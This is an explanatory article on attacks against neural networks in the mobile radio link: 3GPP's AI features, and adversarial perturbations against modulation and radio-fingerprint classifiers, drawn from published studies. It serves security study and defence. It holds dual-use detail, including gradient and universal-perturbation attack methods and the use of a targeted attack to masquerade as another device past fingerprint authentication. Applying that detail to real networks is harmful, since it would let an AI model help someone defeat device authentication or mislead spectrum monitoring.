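# Security of deep learning in the radio link between devices and base stations

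## Neural networks between a device and a base station

The radio link of a mobile network connects a device to a base station. The device, called user equipment (UE) in the standards, is a phone, a sensor or any other radio terminal. The base station, called a gNodeB (gNB) in 5G, is the network's radio node and serves many devices at once. Engineers traditionally designed each step of this link by hand, using formulas from statistics and information theory. Over the past decade, researchers have replaced some of these steps with neural networks, and the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the standards for mobile networks, has begun to specify how devices and base stations should run them.

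These networks can be easier to attack than ordinary software. A receiver takes its input from the open air, so anyone with a transmitter can add something to it without breaking into the system.

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its *weights*. During training, a program feeds in examples, measures the error with a loss function $L$, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

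$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w L(f_w(x), y)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct output, $f_w(x)$ the network's output and $\eta$ the step size. After training, the weights are fixed and the network only computes outputs from inputs, which is called inference. The same calculus also gives $\nabla_x L$, the direction in which a small change to the *input* increases the error fastest. An attacker who can compute this direction knows how to change the input to fool the network.

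### One transmission, step by step

To send a photo, a phone encrypts the bits, adds redundant bits so that the receiver can correct errors, and maps small groups of bits to complex numbers. In one common scheme, 16-QAM, four bits select one of 16 points in the complex plane. Complex numbers suit radio because one complex number can represent both the amplitude and the phase of a carrier wave at a given instant. Engineers call this number an I/Q sample, after its in-phase and quadrature parts, and a neural network receives it as two real numbers.

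To send many of these numbers at once, 5G uses orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM). The transmitter divides its band into narrow subcarriers, typically 15 or 30 kHz apart, puts one complex number on each, and converts the set into a short piece of waveform with an inverse Fourier transform. The receiver reverses the transform to recover a grid of complex numbers, with frequency on one axis and time on the other. 6G should keep these basics. Montojo (2026), writing for the chip maker Qualcomm in *Building the 6G standard*, says that 3GPP has already made 5G technologies the foundation of the 6G air interface, and RCR Wireless News (2026) dates the main agreements to August and October 2025.

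On the way, the wave bounces off walls and cars, and the copies add up at the antenna. Engineers call the combined effect the *channel*. OFDM has the pleasant property that, on each narrow subcarrier $k$, the channel amounts to multiplication by a single complex number $H_k$:

$$Y_k = H_k X_k + N_k$$

The phone sent $X_k$, the base station received $Y_k$, and $N_k$ is noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal's power divided by the noise's, which engineers state in decibels as $10 \log_{10}$ of the ratio. Equal powers give 0 dB, a signal a hundred times stronger than the noise gives 20 dB, and one ten times weaker gives −10 dB. A 3GPP working group chose SNRs of 5 and 12.5 dB, where the signal has about 3 and 18 times the noise's power, for the simulated link data that will train one of the networks described below (3GPP, *Ad-hoc minutes for NR_AIML_air_Ph2*, 2026). Papers on attacks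 also give the attacker's strength in decibels, as a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), which is the attack's power or energy divided by that of the legitimate signal.

To undo the channel, the base station has to measure it. So the phone fills some cells of the grid with *pilots*, signals whose values the receiver has in advance, and the base station divides what arrived by what it knows the phone sent. Now let an attacker transmit $A_k$ at the same moment, through a channel $G_k$ of its own. The estimate becomes

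$$\hat H_k = \frac{Y_k}{X_k} = H_k + \frac{N_k + G_k A_k}{X_k}$$

The fraction contains both the attacker's term and the noise, and the base station cannot separate them by division alone. The usual measure of the damage is the normalized mean-square error (NMSE), the energy of the estimation error divided by the energy of the channel.

The phone also sends the base station a report on the radio channel. A modern base station aims its transmissions by weighting the signal on each of its many antennas, which requires knowing the channel from itself to the phone. Where the two directions use different frequencies, the base station cannot determine this channel directly from the phone's transmissions, so it sends its own pilots, which the phone measures and reports back. The measurement is called channel state information (CSI). Neural networks can now be used at almost every step of the radio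 path, from sending the photo to reporting CSI.

### The neural components

| Component | Input | Output | Where it runs | Standing in 3GPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal classifier | A window of I/Q samples | A label, such as a modulation type or "radar" | Base station, edge server or sensing device | None; a research topic |
| Neural receiver | The received OFDM grid, pilots included | A likelihood for each transmitted bit | Base station (uplink) or device (downlink) | Vendor's own choice |
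| CSI encoder | The measured downlink channel | A short string of bits | Device | Release 20, in progress |
| CSI decoder | That string of bits | The rebuilt channel description | Base station | Release 20, in progress |
| CSI predictor | Past channel measurements | The channel a few milliseconds ahead | Device | Release 19 |
| Beam predictor | Signal strength on some beams, or at earlier times | The best beam, now or later | Device or base station | Release 19 |
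| Positioning model | Channel measurements | Coordinates, or an aid such as a line-of-sight flag | Device, base station or location server | Release 19 |

Researchers have studied attacks on the signal classifier for longer than attacks on the other components, although it is the furthest from the standards. A typical research version takes 128 I/Q samples as a 2 × 128 array of real numbers and outputs one of about a dozen modulation types. An operator could use such a classifier to spot interference or find free spectrum.

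A neural receiver takes over the division by the pilots and the bit decisions that follow. The transmitter needs no information about this. Lin (2026) points out in *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface* that AI that only improves an algorithm inside one node leaves the air interface unchanged, so there is nothing to standardize unless the other end changes its behaviour to match. In Lin's example, a neural receiver needs fewer pilots, so the base station has to signal to the device which pilot pattern applies, and both need a full-density pattern to return to when the neural network performs badly. Using fewer pilots leaves more room for data but gives each remaining pilot more weight in the estimate, which would presumably help an attacker.

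In the set-up that 3GPP chose for comparing CSI encoder and decoder designs, the base station has 32 antenna ports and divides the band into 18 sub-bands. For each sub-band, the device works out the 32 complex antenna weights that would best deliver a data stream to it (an eigenvector of the channel's covariance matrix). This gives 576 complex numbers, or 1,152 real ones, for each parallel stream. The dataset format that 3GPP agreed is organised in the same way, by sample, real and imaginary part, sub-band, port and stream. The encoder compresses the 1,152 numbers into 64 and rounds each to two bits. The device sends the resulting 128 bits over the air, and the decoder rebuilds the weights from them.

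How well it does so is a matter of direction. If $w$ is the true vector of weights and $\tilde w$ the rebuilt one, the standard measure is the squared generalized cosine similarity (SGCS):

$$\text{SGCS} = \frac{|\tilde w^H w|^2}{\|\tilde w\|^2 \, \|w\|^2}$$

It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. In simulations by the equipment maker ZTE, reproduced in 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026), the strongest stream scored 0.745 with 64 bits, 0.819 with 128 and 0.917 with 384. Other companies got different values with the same numbers of bits. The decoder's output has noticeable error even without an attack, which makes an attack harder to recognize from the error alone.

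The CSI predictor compensates for outdated reports. 5G devices typically send a report every 40 to 160 milliseconds, according to Huang, Wen and Li (2025) in *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN*, and in a moving car the channel changes well before the next one. The predictor uses past measurements to estimate the channel 4 or 8 milliseconds ahead. Huang and colleagues allow for a predictor at either end of the link, but Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML for Mobile Networks*, describe the Release 19 version as a model in the device. Huang and colleagues describe three ways for the network to monitor the predictor. The device can compute the SGCS of its own predictions and send a one-bit flag after several bad scores in a row, it can send the score itself, or it can send both the prediction and the measured channel so that the base station can compute the score.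 The third option uses the most airtime, and they expect engineers to use it mainly for debugging. In the other two, the base station relies on the device's own assessment without checking it.

Beam predictors matter most at millimetre-wave frequencies, where a base station concentrates its power into narrow beams and has to find the right one for each device. Testing every beam takes time. Gao and colleagues describe two shortcuts in the 3GPP work. The model can predict the best beam from measurements on a different set of beams, or the best future beam from past measurements on the same set. One 3GPP metric is how often the model's top few predictions include at least one of the truly best beams.

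Positioning models come in two forms as well. A direct model maps a channel measurement straight to coordinates, which relies on each spot in a building having its own pattern of echoes. An assisted model estimates an intermediate quantity, such as a distance, an angle or the probability that the path is free of obstacles, which conventional geometric methods then use to calculate the position. The model can run in the device, the base station or the network's location server. *AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, 2025) adds the core network's data-analytics function to that list.

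### One-sided and two-sided models

All of these except the CSI encoder and decoder are *one-sided*, meaning that one node does the whole inference and exchanges ordinary signals and reports with the other. A CSI encoder and its decoder form a *two-sided* model. *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning (2025)* describes how the encoder in the device compresses the channel information and a compatible decoder at the base station reconstructs it. Neither half is useful alone, and a decoder that has never trained with a given encoder may produce meaningless output from its bits.

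Where the model runs determines what an attacker can reach. In Lin's account of the responsibilities, when the model is in the device, raw measurements stay there and only the configured outputs are sent over the air. When the model is in the network, the device sends standard reports and the model's state stays in the network. A two-sided model sends a new kind of signal over the air, a learned code whose meaning depends on the device and network halves matching.

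That matching is also a commercial problem, because phones and base stations come from rival companies that would rather not share their models. 3GPP's objectives for Release 20, as quoted in its summary, contain three remedies. 3GPP could publish a complete reference model, standardize the encoder's structure and let companies exchange the weights, or standardize a dataset format so that one company can train its half on data from the other. A published reference model would also help attackers, who could download and study a close match for the encoder in a phone.

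By May 2026 the working group's baseline for the encoder was a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, with four blocks and an internal width of 64. The group aims to keep the encoder within 500,000 weights and 8 million arithmetic operations per report, according to 3GPP's draft minutes. An encoder of that size would be a small download, and a laptop could run it easily.

### What 3GPP has specified so far

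3GPP organizes its work into numbered releases. Within a release, a study produces a non-binding technical report, and a work item produces the specifications that equipment makers implement. Papers on AI in the radio link sometimes don't distinguish between the two, so it is worth checking which one a date refers to.

Release 18 contained only a study of AI for the air interface, which 3GPP closed in December 2023. The resulting report, TR 38.843, covers CSI feedback (compression and prediction), beam management and positioning. It sets out simulation settings and measures of success, but Gao and colleagues note that it provides no standard dataset or recommended baseline model. Research groups have therefore compared attacks and defences on models and data they chose themselves.

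In Release 19, 3GPP turned part of the study into specification. The current text of TS 38.300, the general description of the 5G radio network, limits the AI enhancements to "beam management, CSI prediction and positioning". *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026), a briefing by the chair of 3GPP's system group and a former chair of its radio group, summarizes the result as a general framework for one-sided models plus those three uses. According to 3GPP, the features were complete in September 2025 and the protocols were stable that December. The performance requirements were 25 per cent complete in September 2025, with a target date of March 2026, according to 3GPP's *Status Report to TSG* (2025). 3GPP was still correcting the beam-prediction text in February 2026. The completion of the specifications does not mean that an operator has switched the features on.

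Two-sided CSI compression is part of Release 20. 3GPP approved the work in June 2025 and limited it to Case 0, in which the encoder compresses a single snapshot of the channel without using earlier ones. The objectives include a procedure for pairing encoders with decoders, rules for rounding the encoder's output to bits, collection of training data and monitoring of performance. In February 2026, 3GPP settled how to split the bits among parallel streams in the 384-bit setting. In May 2026, it fixed the encoder's baseline but left the decoder's size open, and companies were still debating how much data to generate. Jain and Chen give March 2027 as the date for freezing the detailed protocols and June 2027 for the message formats. Because the standard is unfinished, every published attack on CSI compression so far has targeted a researcher's model.

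For 6G, Release 20 contains only studies, and Release 21 will contain the first specifications. In March 2026, 3GPP's chairs proposed freezing the message formats in those specifications in March 2029. RCR Wireless News reports that the June plenary in Singapore finalized the timeline.

### Four kinds of attack

An *evasion attack* changes a model's input during use to cause a wrong output. In radio, the attacker usually transmits an *adversarial perturbation*, a small signal computed to exploit the model's weaknesses. This signal combines with the legitimate one in the air.

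*Poisoning* corrupts the training data or the model updates so that the trained model behaves badly. The attacker may have left long before an operator deploys the model.

A *backdoor*, or Trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phase rotation. The model performs normally on all other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test will miss the backdoor.

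A *privacy attack* extracts information from a model, its outputs or the data sent to it. For example, an attacker can learn whether a certain device contributed to the training set, or where a phone was when it measured the channel. The attack does not affect how the model works, so monitoring the model's performance does not reveal it.

An attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute $\nabla_x L$ exactly. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or their effects, such as whether the base station acknowledges a block of data. Black-box attackers often train a *surrogate model*, a copy that imitates the target, and compute the attack on the copy. White-box results are best read as an upper limit on what an attacker could do with the same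 power and timing, rather than a prediction of what one will do.

### What 5G encrypts, and what it cannot

5G's cryptography works on bits. The Packet Data Convergence Protocol (PDCP), which sits above the layers that schedule and transmit data, encrypts the phone's photo before the phone turns it into a waveform. PDCP can also provide integrity protection. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code does not match. 3GPP's security specification, TS 33.501, requires integrity protection for the messages that control the radio connection once security is active, with narrow exceptions such as some emergency calls. For user data, devices and base stations must support integrity protection, but the operator decides whether to turn it on. The operator also decides whether to use encryption.

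Anything that does not pass through PDCP gets neither encryption nor integrity protection. This includes the system information broadcast by the base station, its moment-to-moment scheduling commands, and the short control elements of a layer below PDCP. 3GPP's security group is considering whether those control elements create any risk beyond plain jamming, according to Jain and Chen. CSI and beam reports are also unprotected, because they travel as physical-layer control information. Most of these reports carry a checksum, but it only detects errors caused by noise. It uses no key, so an attacker can compute it as easily as the phone can.

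The gap is hard to close for pilots, even in principle. A receiver needs its channel estimate before it can decode any bits, so at that stage it has no message to decrypt and no code to check. Many pilot sequences follow public formulas from values such as the cell's identity number, because a phone that has just switched on must be able to find and measure a cell with which it shares no key. Engineers could give a connected device secret pilots, which an attacker could not forge, but the attacker's term in the estimate above would remain because interference adds to any signal, secret or public. The channel itself cannot be signed either, because it is not a message that anyone sends.

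Cryptography can give *payload integrity*, assurance that data arrived as the sender sent it. *Acquisition integrity* is assurance that a measurement was true when the device made it. For example, a sensor records I/Q samples and forwards them to a classifier at the base station. One sample should be 0.80 + 0.30j, but a hidden transmitter adds −0.05 + 0.04j, so the sensor records 0.75 + 0.34j. The perturbation has about 1/178 of the signal's energy, a PSR of −22.5 dB. The sensor encrypts the recorded value, attaches an integrity code and sends it. The code matches at the base station because the value did not change in transit, and the classifier processes 0.75 + 0.34j.

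## Adversarial signals sent over the air

The hidden transmitter in the example above changed one I/Q sample. To make a classifier output the wrong label, an attacker transmits a whole sequence of such small numbers at the same time as the legitimate signal, and the receiver gets the sum:

$$y = hx + gd + n, \qquad \|d\|^2 \le P$$

Here $x$ is the legitimate signal, $d$ the attacker's signal and $n$ the noise, each a list of complex numbers with one entry per sample. The channel from the legitimate transmitter to the receiver is $h$, and the channel from the attacker to the receiver is $g$. The energy of the attacker's signal, $\|d\|^2$, is the sum of its squared magnitudes and can be at most $P$. Over a short window and a narrow band, $h$ and $g$ are each close to a single complex number. Otherwise each holds one number per sample, as in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based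 Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020).

The attacker chooses $d$, but the classifier receives $gd$, and this difference causes most of the attacker's difficulties. The PSR at the receiver is the ratio of the power of $gd$ to that of $hx$, so it depends on distance as well as transmit power. In free space, an attacker that transmits at the same power as the legitimate transmitter, but is ten times as far from the receiver, produces a PSR of −20 dB.

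### Computing the signal

Assume for now that the attacker knows the classifier's weights, the received signal $hx$ and the channel $g$. Finding the weakest signal that changes the label is still hard, because a neural network is a complicated nonlinear function. The usual shortcut treats the loss as a straight line near the current input. With $r = gd$ for the perturbation as received, and each complex number written as two real ones,

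$$L(hx + r) \approx L(hx) + r \cdot \nabla L$$

Because the loss rises fastest along its gradient, the best perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ is

$$r = \varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|}$$

The fast gradient method is a one-step attack. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label computes the loss for that label and moves the signal against its gradient. A popular variant, the fast gradient *sign* method, changes every real component by the same amount, up or down. This suits a limit on the largest change to any one component, but a transmitter has a limit on its total power.

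To deliver $r$, the attacker sends $d = r/g$. If $g$ differs from sample to sample, this signal uses the most power where the channel is weakest. Under a limit on transmitted power, the same linear calculation gives $d \propto g^* \nabla L$, where $g^*$ is the complex conjugate of $g$. This signal puts the power where the channel is strong. When $g$ is one number for the whole window, the two signals are the same.

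An iterated attack, commonly called projected gradient descent, takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats, scaling the total back whenever it exceeds the limit. Recomputing helps because the gradient changes direction along the way. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) describes an attack that computes only one gradient for each possible wrong label. It then finds the shortest step in that direction that changes the output, by repeatedly halving an interval, and uses the shortest step found across all the labels. Kim and colleagues point out that full power isn't always best, because the boundary between two labels in a neural network can have a complicated shape.

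### Why a directed signal beats noise

A simple example is a linear classifier, which computes a score $s = w \cdot y + b$ and picks one of two labels by the sign of $s$. Its input $y$ is 64 I/Q samples, or 128 real numbers. Adding a perturbation $r$ to the input changes the score by $w \cdot r$. If $r$ has length $\varepsilon$, the score rises by $\varepsilon \|w\|$ when $r$ points in the direction of $w$ and falls by the same amount when it points in the opposite direction.

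Random noise of the same energy spreads evenly over all 128 dimensions, and only the part along $w$ affects the score. On average that part holds 1/128 of the energy, so the typical shift is

$$\frac{\varepsilon \|w\|}{\sqrt{128}} \approx 0.09 \, \varepsilon \|w\|$$

The shift grows with amplitude and power is amplitude squared, so noise needs 128 times the power, or $10 \log_{10} 128 \approx 21$ dB more, to produce the same typical shift.

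For example, let each legitimate sample have a power of 1, which gives the window an energy of 64, and let $\|w\| = 1$. A perturbation at a PSR of −20 dB has an energy of 0.64 and a length of 0.8. If it points in the best direction for the attacker, it moves the score by 0.8. Noise of equal power typically moves the score by 0.07, and half the time the shift helps the defender. Noise would need an energy of about 82 to typically move the score by 0.8, which is more than the legitimate signal's 64.

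The advantage grows with the length of the window. An input of 128 samples has 256 real dimensions, which widens the gap to 24 dB. A classifier can be very good at ignoring noise and still be easy to attack, because averaging over many dimensions suppresses only signals that don't line up with $w$.

A neural network differs from the linear model in several ways. Its gradient depends on the input, so a direction that works near the starting point may work poorly by the time the perturbation reaches the boundary. It usually has more than two labels, and noise can cross whichever boundary is close. Engineers also train radio classifiers on noisy examples, which can make them more tolerant of noise than the linear model suggests and widen the gap. At very high power the comparison no longer holds, because noise destroys the information any classifier would need. So 21 dB is a guide to the size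 of the effect, and a measured gap could be larger or smaller.

### What the attacker has to get right

The calculation above gave the attacker perfect knowledge of $g$. Suppose that the true channel differs from the attacker's estimate by a phase $p$. Every received sample then turns by the same angle, $r$ becomes $e^{jp} r$, and the shift in the linear score becomes

$$\varepsilon \|w\| \cos p$$

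With a phase error of 30°, the attacker's signal keeps 87 per cent of its effect. At 60° it keeps half, and the attacker needs four times the power to make up for the loss. At 90° it has no effect. Beyond 90° the cosine is negative, so the signal moves the score away from the boundary and makes the correct label safer, and more power strengthens this effect.

At 3.5 GHz, a common 5G frequency, the wavelength is 8.6 cm, so an error of 2.1 cm in the path length shifts the phase by 90°. An attacker who does not know the phase helps the defender half the time and keeps at least half the intended effect only a third of the time. This is still much better than sending noise, because all the energy goes into the part of the signal that the classifier uses. The average of $\cos^2 p$ over all phases is 1/2, compared with 1/128 for noise, so the typical shift matches that of noise with 64 times the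 power, or 18 dB more.

The phase also drifts if the attacker's oscillator runs at a slightly different frequency from the one the receiver expects. At a million samples per second, an offset of only 3.9 kHz, about one part in a million of a 3.5 GHz carrier, shifts the phase by half a turn over a window of 128 samples. If the attacker starts with the right phase and the classifier weighs the samples equally, the second half of the window cancels the effect of the first. The survey *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the channel response and the offsets in timing, frequency and phase among the unknowns in any signal that a modulation classifier receives. An attacker's signal has the same unknowns, with its own values.

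Timing works in a similar way. If the perturbation arrives $\tau$ samples late, its effect shrinks by the correlation between $w$ and a copy of $w$ shifted by $\tau$:

$$\rho(\tau) = \frac{\operatorname{Re} \sum_k w_k^* \, w_{k-\tau}}{\|w\|^2}$$

A timing error of one sample hardly matters if the weights change slowly from one sample to the next, but if they look like noise, $\rho$ drops to about 0.09 and the attack is about as effective as sending noise. The timing precision the attacker needs depends on the sampling rate. A radio signal travels 300 metres in one sample at a million samples per second, and three metres at a hundred million. At the lower rate, the attacker's processing delay matters more than its position.

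An error in the strength of $g$ is less serious. A signal that arrives at half the expected amplitude has half the effect, but still in the right direction, and the attacker can send more power if the limit allows it. But the strength varies a lot. Kim and colleagues model $g$ with loss over distance, random shadowing by obstacles and Rayleigh fading, which describes many echoes without a dominant path. In Rayleigh fading, the received power is a tenth of its average or less about 10% of the time, and the phase is completely random. In their review of the field, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) explain that the channel can weaken a perturbation or change its direction, and the attacker has to allow for both.

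The attacker also needs the input $hx$ to compute the gradient, but by the time a window of the signal has been recorded, it is too late to perturb that window. This doesn't matter for the linear classifier, whose gradient is $w$ for every input, but a neural network's gradient varies with the input. A *universal perturbation* is a single signal $v$ used for all inputs, and it relies on their gradients having a component in common. To a first approximation, its effect on a given input is the effect of an attack tailored to that input times the cosine of the angle between $v$ and the input's gradient.

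The attacker may not know the weights either. An attacker on an image-recognition service can submit pictures and read the answers, but Adesina and colleagues note that a radio attacker usually can't query the classifier. The radio attacker has to watch what the network does next, and trains its surrogate model on signals received through a different channel from the receiver's.

### Attacks on modulation classifiers

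A modulation classifier identifies how a transmitter turns bits into complex numbers. An ordinary 5G phone doesn't need one, because the base station announces the modulation in advance. An attack on the classifier therefore misleads whoever is monitoring the spectrum but doesn't by itself disrupt phone calls.

In an early and influential demonstration, Sadeghi and Larsson attacked VT-CNN2, a small convolutional network that takes 128 I/Q samples and chooses among 11 modulations. The network was trained and tested on RML2016.10a, a public dataset of 220,000 simulated signals at SNRs from −20 to 18 dB. With full knowledge of the network and the input, they made it misclassify every signal using perturbations no stronger than the noise. At an SNR of 10 dB, that corresponds to a PSR of −10 dB.

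They then dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the input. They computed the gradients for a random set of signals, scaled each gradient to length 1, and took the first principal component, which is the direction $v$ that maximizes the sum of squared cosines with those gradients. Squaring removes the sign, so $v$ isn't guaranteed to push every signal towards an error. In their simulations, it still cut the classifier's accuracy by half at a PSR of −10 dB, while noise of the same power did far less. Computing $v$ from 50 signals took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for an earlier method.

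In two further tests by Sadeghi and Larsson, the attack needed neither the target model nor the timing. In one, they computed the perturbation on a surrogate model with a different architecture, and it did roughly as much damage to the real target. In the other, they shifted the perturbation by a random number of samples, wrapping the end round to the beginning, and it remained nearly as harmful. Such wrapping would occur in practice if the attacker repeated the same 128 samples without pause, because every window that the receiver cuts out would then contain a wrapped copy. However, the simulation adds the perturbation directly to the receiver's input, so no $g$ changes its phase or strength.

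Kim and colleagues used the same dataset and classifier but restored $g$, so the perturbation passed through a fading channel on its way to the receiver. With limited power, an attacker who ignored the channel failed to fool the classifier. An attacker who was synchronized with the transmitter and knew the channel, the received signal and the weights reduced the classifier's accuracy significantly. For an attacker who knew only the statistics of the channel, Kim and colleagues again looked for a common direction, by applying principal component analysis to many simulated channels.

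They also found that a perturbation computed for one receiver didn't fool a second one elsewhere, because it reached that receiver through a different channel. This follows from the cosine rule if the phases at the two receivers are unrelated. To fool several receivers with one transmission, the attacker has to know all the channels and find a compromise between them. Kim and colleagues simulated this, calling it a broadcast attack, and gave the example of sensors in different places that jointly check who is transmitting. Adding sensors therefore means the attacker must know more channels, but it doesn't rule out the attack.

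An attacker who can't learn the phase can try to find a signal that works at any phase. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, took this approach. They trained a second neural network, the generator, which turns a random number $z$ into a perturbation $G(z)$ without any information about the current signal. Each training step works as follows:

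1. Draw a batch of legitimate signals and a random $z$.
2. Compute $G(z)$ and scale it down if it exceeds the power limit.
3. Rotate it by a random phase, the same for all samples.
4. Add it to the signals and run the target classifier.
5. Adjust the generator's weights to increase the classifier's loss.

The linear model can't explain how such an attack could succeed. Averaged over all phases, $e^{jp} r$ is zero, so the first-order effect of any perturbation cancels. The attacker must instead rely on the curvature of the loss and find directions in which the loss rises whatever the phase. For small perturbations, this effect grows with the perturbation's power instead of its amplitude, so halving the amplitude cuts the effect to a quarter, compared with a half when the phase is known. The attack should therefore weaken quickly at low power.

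The random number $z$ also lets a generator send a different vector each time, which is meant to make the perturbation harder to estimate and remove. If the attacker always sends the same vector, a defender can estimate it by transmitting known pilots, subtracting them from the received signal and averaging the remainder. Bahramali and colleagues did this with 10,000 pilots, and subtracting the result removed almost all of the effect of a single universal perturbation. The generator's outputs were at first so similar that the averaging still worked, so they added a training term that rewards differences between successive perturbations.

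The tests of the modulation classifier used an SNR of 10 dB and PSRs from −20 to −10 dB. Without a defence, the generator was not significantly better than a single vector. With subtraction, the single vector lowered accuracy only from 0.69 to 0.67, while the generator lowered it to 0.23. In that test the defender knew the generator's architecture and had trained a copy on the same data, but the copy had different weights. Subtracting the copy's perturbations apparently made the attack stronger, which is plausible because subtracting the wrong perturbation amounts to adding a second one. A defender with the attacker's exact generator did cancel the attack, but it is hard to see how anyone would obtain it. Training the classifier on attacked examples was less effective than subtraction and, like subtraction, worked better against the single vector than against the generator.

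In a separate experiment, Bahramali and colleagues attacked a learned transmission code instead of a modulation classifier, and disguised the perturbations as natural noise. The F1 score of a detector trying to distinguish the two fell from 0.99 to 0.61, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The disguise weakened the attack slightly, but lowering the detector's score further, to 0.53, weakened it much more.

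In these simulations the phase was random, but the perturbation stayed aligned with the input window and arrived at a fixed power. Sadeghi and Larsson had made the timing random but not the phase. An attacker on a real link would have to cope with random phase and random timing at once.

### Attacks on radio fingerprints

No two transmitters are exactly alike. Mixers, oscillators and power amplifiers leave the factory with small deviations that distort the waveform slightly, and a classifier can learn to recognize a device by them. This is radio frequency fingerprinting. In *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting For Wireless Security* (Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues, 2025), a survey, the received signal of device $k$ is

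$$y(t) = R\big(h * F_k(x(t))\big) + n(t)$$

where $F_k$ stands for the distortions of that device's hardware, $R$ for those of the receiver and $*$ for the effect of the channel over time. The distortions are too small to disturb communication. The survey recommends the method for cheap sensors and similar devices, on which cryptographic authentication can be too demanding. A fingerprint classifier thus makes a security decision, and an attacker gains more by fooling it than by fooling a modulation classifier.

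In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that identify transmitters by their radio fingerprints, using recordings from real hardware. A software-defined radio recorded ten transmitters using LoRa, a low-power radio technology for sensors, in an office from two metres away with a clear line of sight. Ma and colleagues used 36,000 packets from each device to train a convolutional network and two recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. The recurrent networks were a long short-term memory (LSTM) network and a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network. All three classifiers identified more than 92 per cent of packets correctly, even on other days. This makes them fairer targets than the classifier in an earlier simulated study with fading channels, which, as Ma and colleagues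 point out, was only 61 per cent accurate before any attack.

| Attack | What the attacker lacks | Target | PSR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated, any wrong device | Nothing | Convolutional | −30 dB | Accuracy falls from 97.6% to 5.2% |
| Iterated, one chosen device | Nothing | Convolutional | −30 dB | 21.3% identified as that device |
| Iterated, one chosen device | Nothing | Convolutional | −25 dB | 71.6% identified as that device |
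| Iterated, one chosen device | Nothing | Convolutional | −5 dB | About 98.9% identified as that device |
| Universal | The model and its training data | LSTM | −30 dB | 88.2% misidentified |
| Universal, starting late | The model, its data and the target's devices | Convolutional | −18 dB | 81.7% misidentified |

Ma and colleagues also report success rates at a PSR of just −54 dB, 87.2 per cent for the one-step attack and 96.2 per cent for the iterated one. They write that success rises with power, but these rates are difficult to reconcile with the first row of the table, which amounts to a success rate of 94.8 per cent at a much higher power. The comparison between the two methods is probably more reliable than the exact power level. White noise at the same levels hardly affected the classifiers.

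Forcing a particular wrong answer takes more power than forcing any wrong answer, as the table shows. The universal attack's success rate never gets far beyond 90 per cent, however strong the attack is, because a strong universal perturbation makes every packet look as if it came from the same device. With ten devices in the test, a tenth of the packets did come from that device and are still identified correctly.

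The universal attack still worked well when Ma and colleagues gave the attacker less information. A perturbation computed from August 2022 recordings misled the convolutional network on about 84 per cent of packets, and did about as well on recordings made four months later. Perturbations computed on an LSTM network had a success rate of around 90 per cent against a GRU network, and vice versa. Transfer to and from the convolutional networks was less reliable, with a success rate of 49.4 per cent for the worst pairing.

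The classifier uses the preamble, the eight identical chirps that start a LoRa packet. The simulated attacker listened to the first two chirps to find the timing, then waited up to a millisecond before interfering. At these LoRa settings a chirp lasts 1.024 milliseconds, so the perturbation covered between 63 and 75 per cent of the preamble. The late start made the attack somewhat less successful, but the attacker could nearly make up for it with more power. Transmitting the perturbation continuously, without regard to the packet's timing, worked less well.

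The last row of the table combines these handicaps. The attacker trained a GRU network on its own group of LoRa devices, used that network to compute a universal perturbation, and sent the perturbation, with the late start, against a convolutional network trained on other devices. Ma and colleagues report a success rate of 81.7 per cent in their results and 80.5 per cent in their conclusion. They report that the rate for noise of the same power was 81.3 per cent lower than the first figure. They probably mean percentage points, in which case the noise misled the classifier on fewer than one packet in a hundred.

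Ma and colleagues used real recordings but added the perturbations to the classifier's input on a computer instead of transmitting them, which they describe as a worst case. The input is a spectrogram, a picture of the signal's power at each frequency and time, processed to suppress the effect of the channel. When two radio waves overlap they interfere, so the spectrogram of their sum is not the sum of their spectrograms. A perturbation of the spectrogram may therefore not correspond to any signal a transmitter could send. For the same reason, the −30 dB in the table doesn't measure transmit power and can't be compared directly with the −10 dB in the papers on modulation classifiers. The test also leaves out the phase. It does show that fingerprint classifiers of different designs, trained on different devices, share weaknesses that one fixed pattern can exploit. Experiments with real transmitters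 are needed to determine whether an attacker can produce such a pattern at a receiver's antenna.

### Jamming, spoofing and concealment

The equation at the start of this section also describes several other uses of a transmitter, and readers can easily mistake results about those uses for evidence about evasion.

In *jamming*, $d$ is noise or another strong signal that drowns out $x$. The jammer needs no information about any neural network, and it succeeds when the receiver can't recover the data. An evasion attack may leave the data readable and change only what a classifier outputs. The two attacks differ partly in degree, because an adversarial perturbation with enough power also jams the receiver.

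In *spoofing*, the attacker sends a complete signal of its own while posing as another device. If no legitimate signal is on the air, the receiver gets only $gd + n$. To pass a fingerprint check, the attacker could also use evasion, adding a perturbation that makes the classifier attribute the false packet to the chosen device. Ma and colleagues have this use in mind when they describe their targeted attack as a way to masquerade as any legitimate device.

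*Concealment* reverses the roles. A transmitter changes its own signal so that an eavesdropper's classifier fails, and the eavesdropper gets

$$y = h(x + d) + n$$

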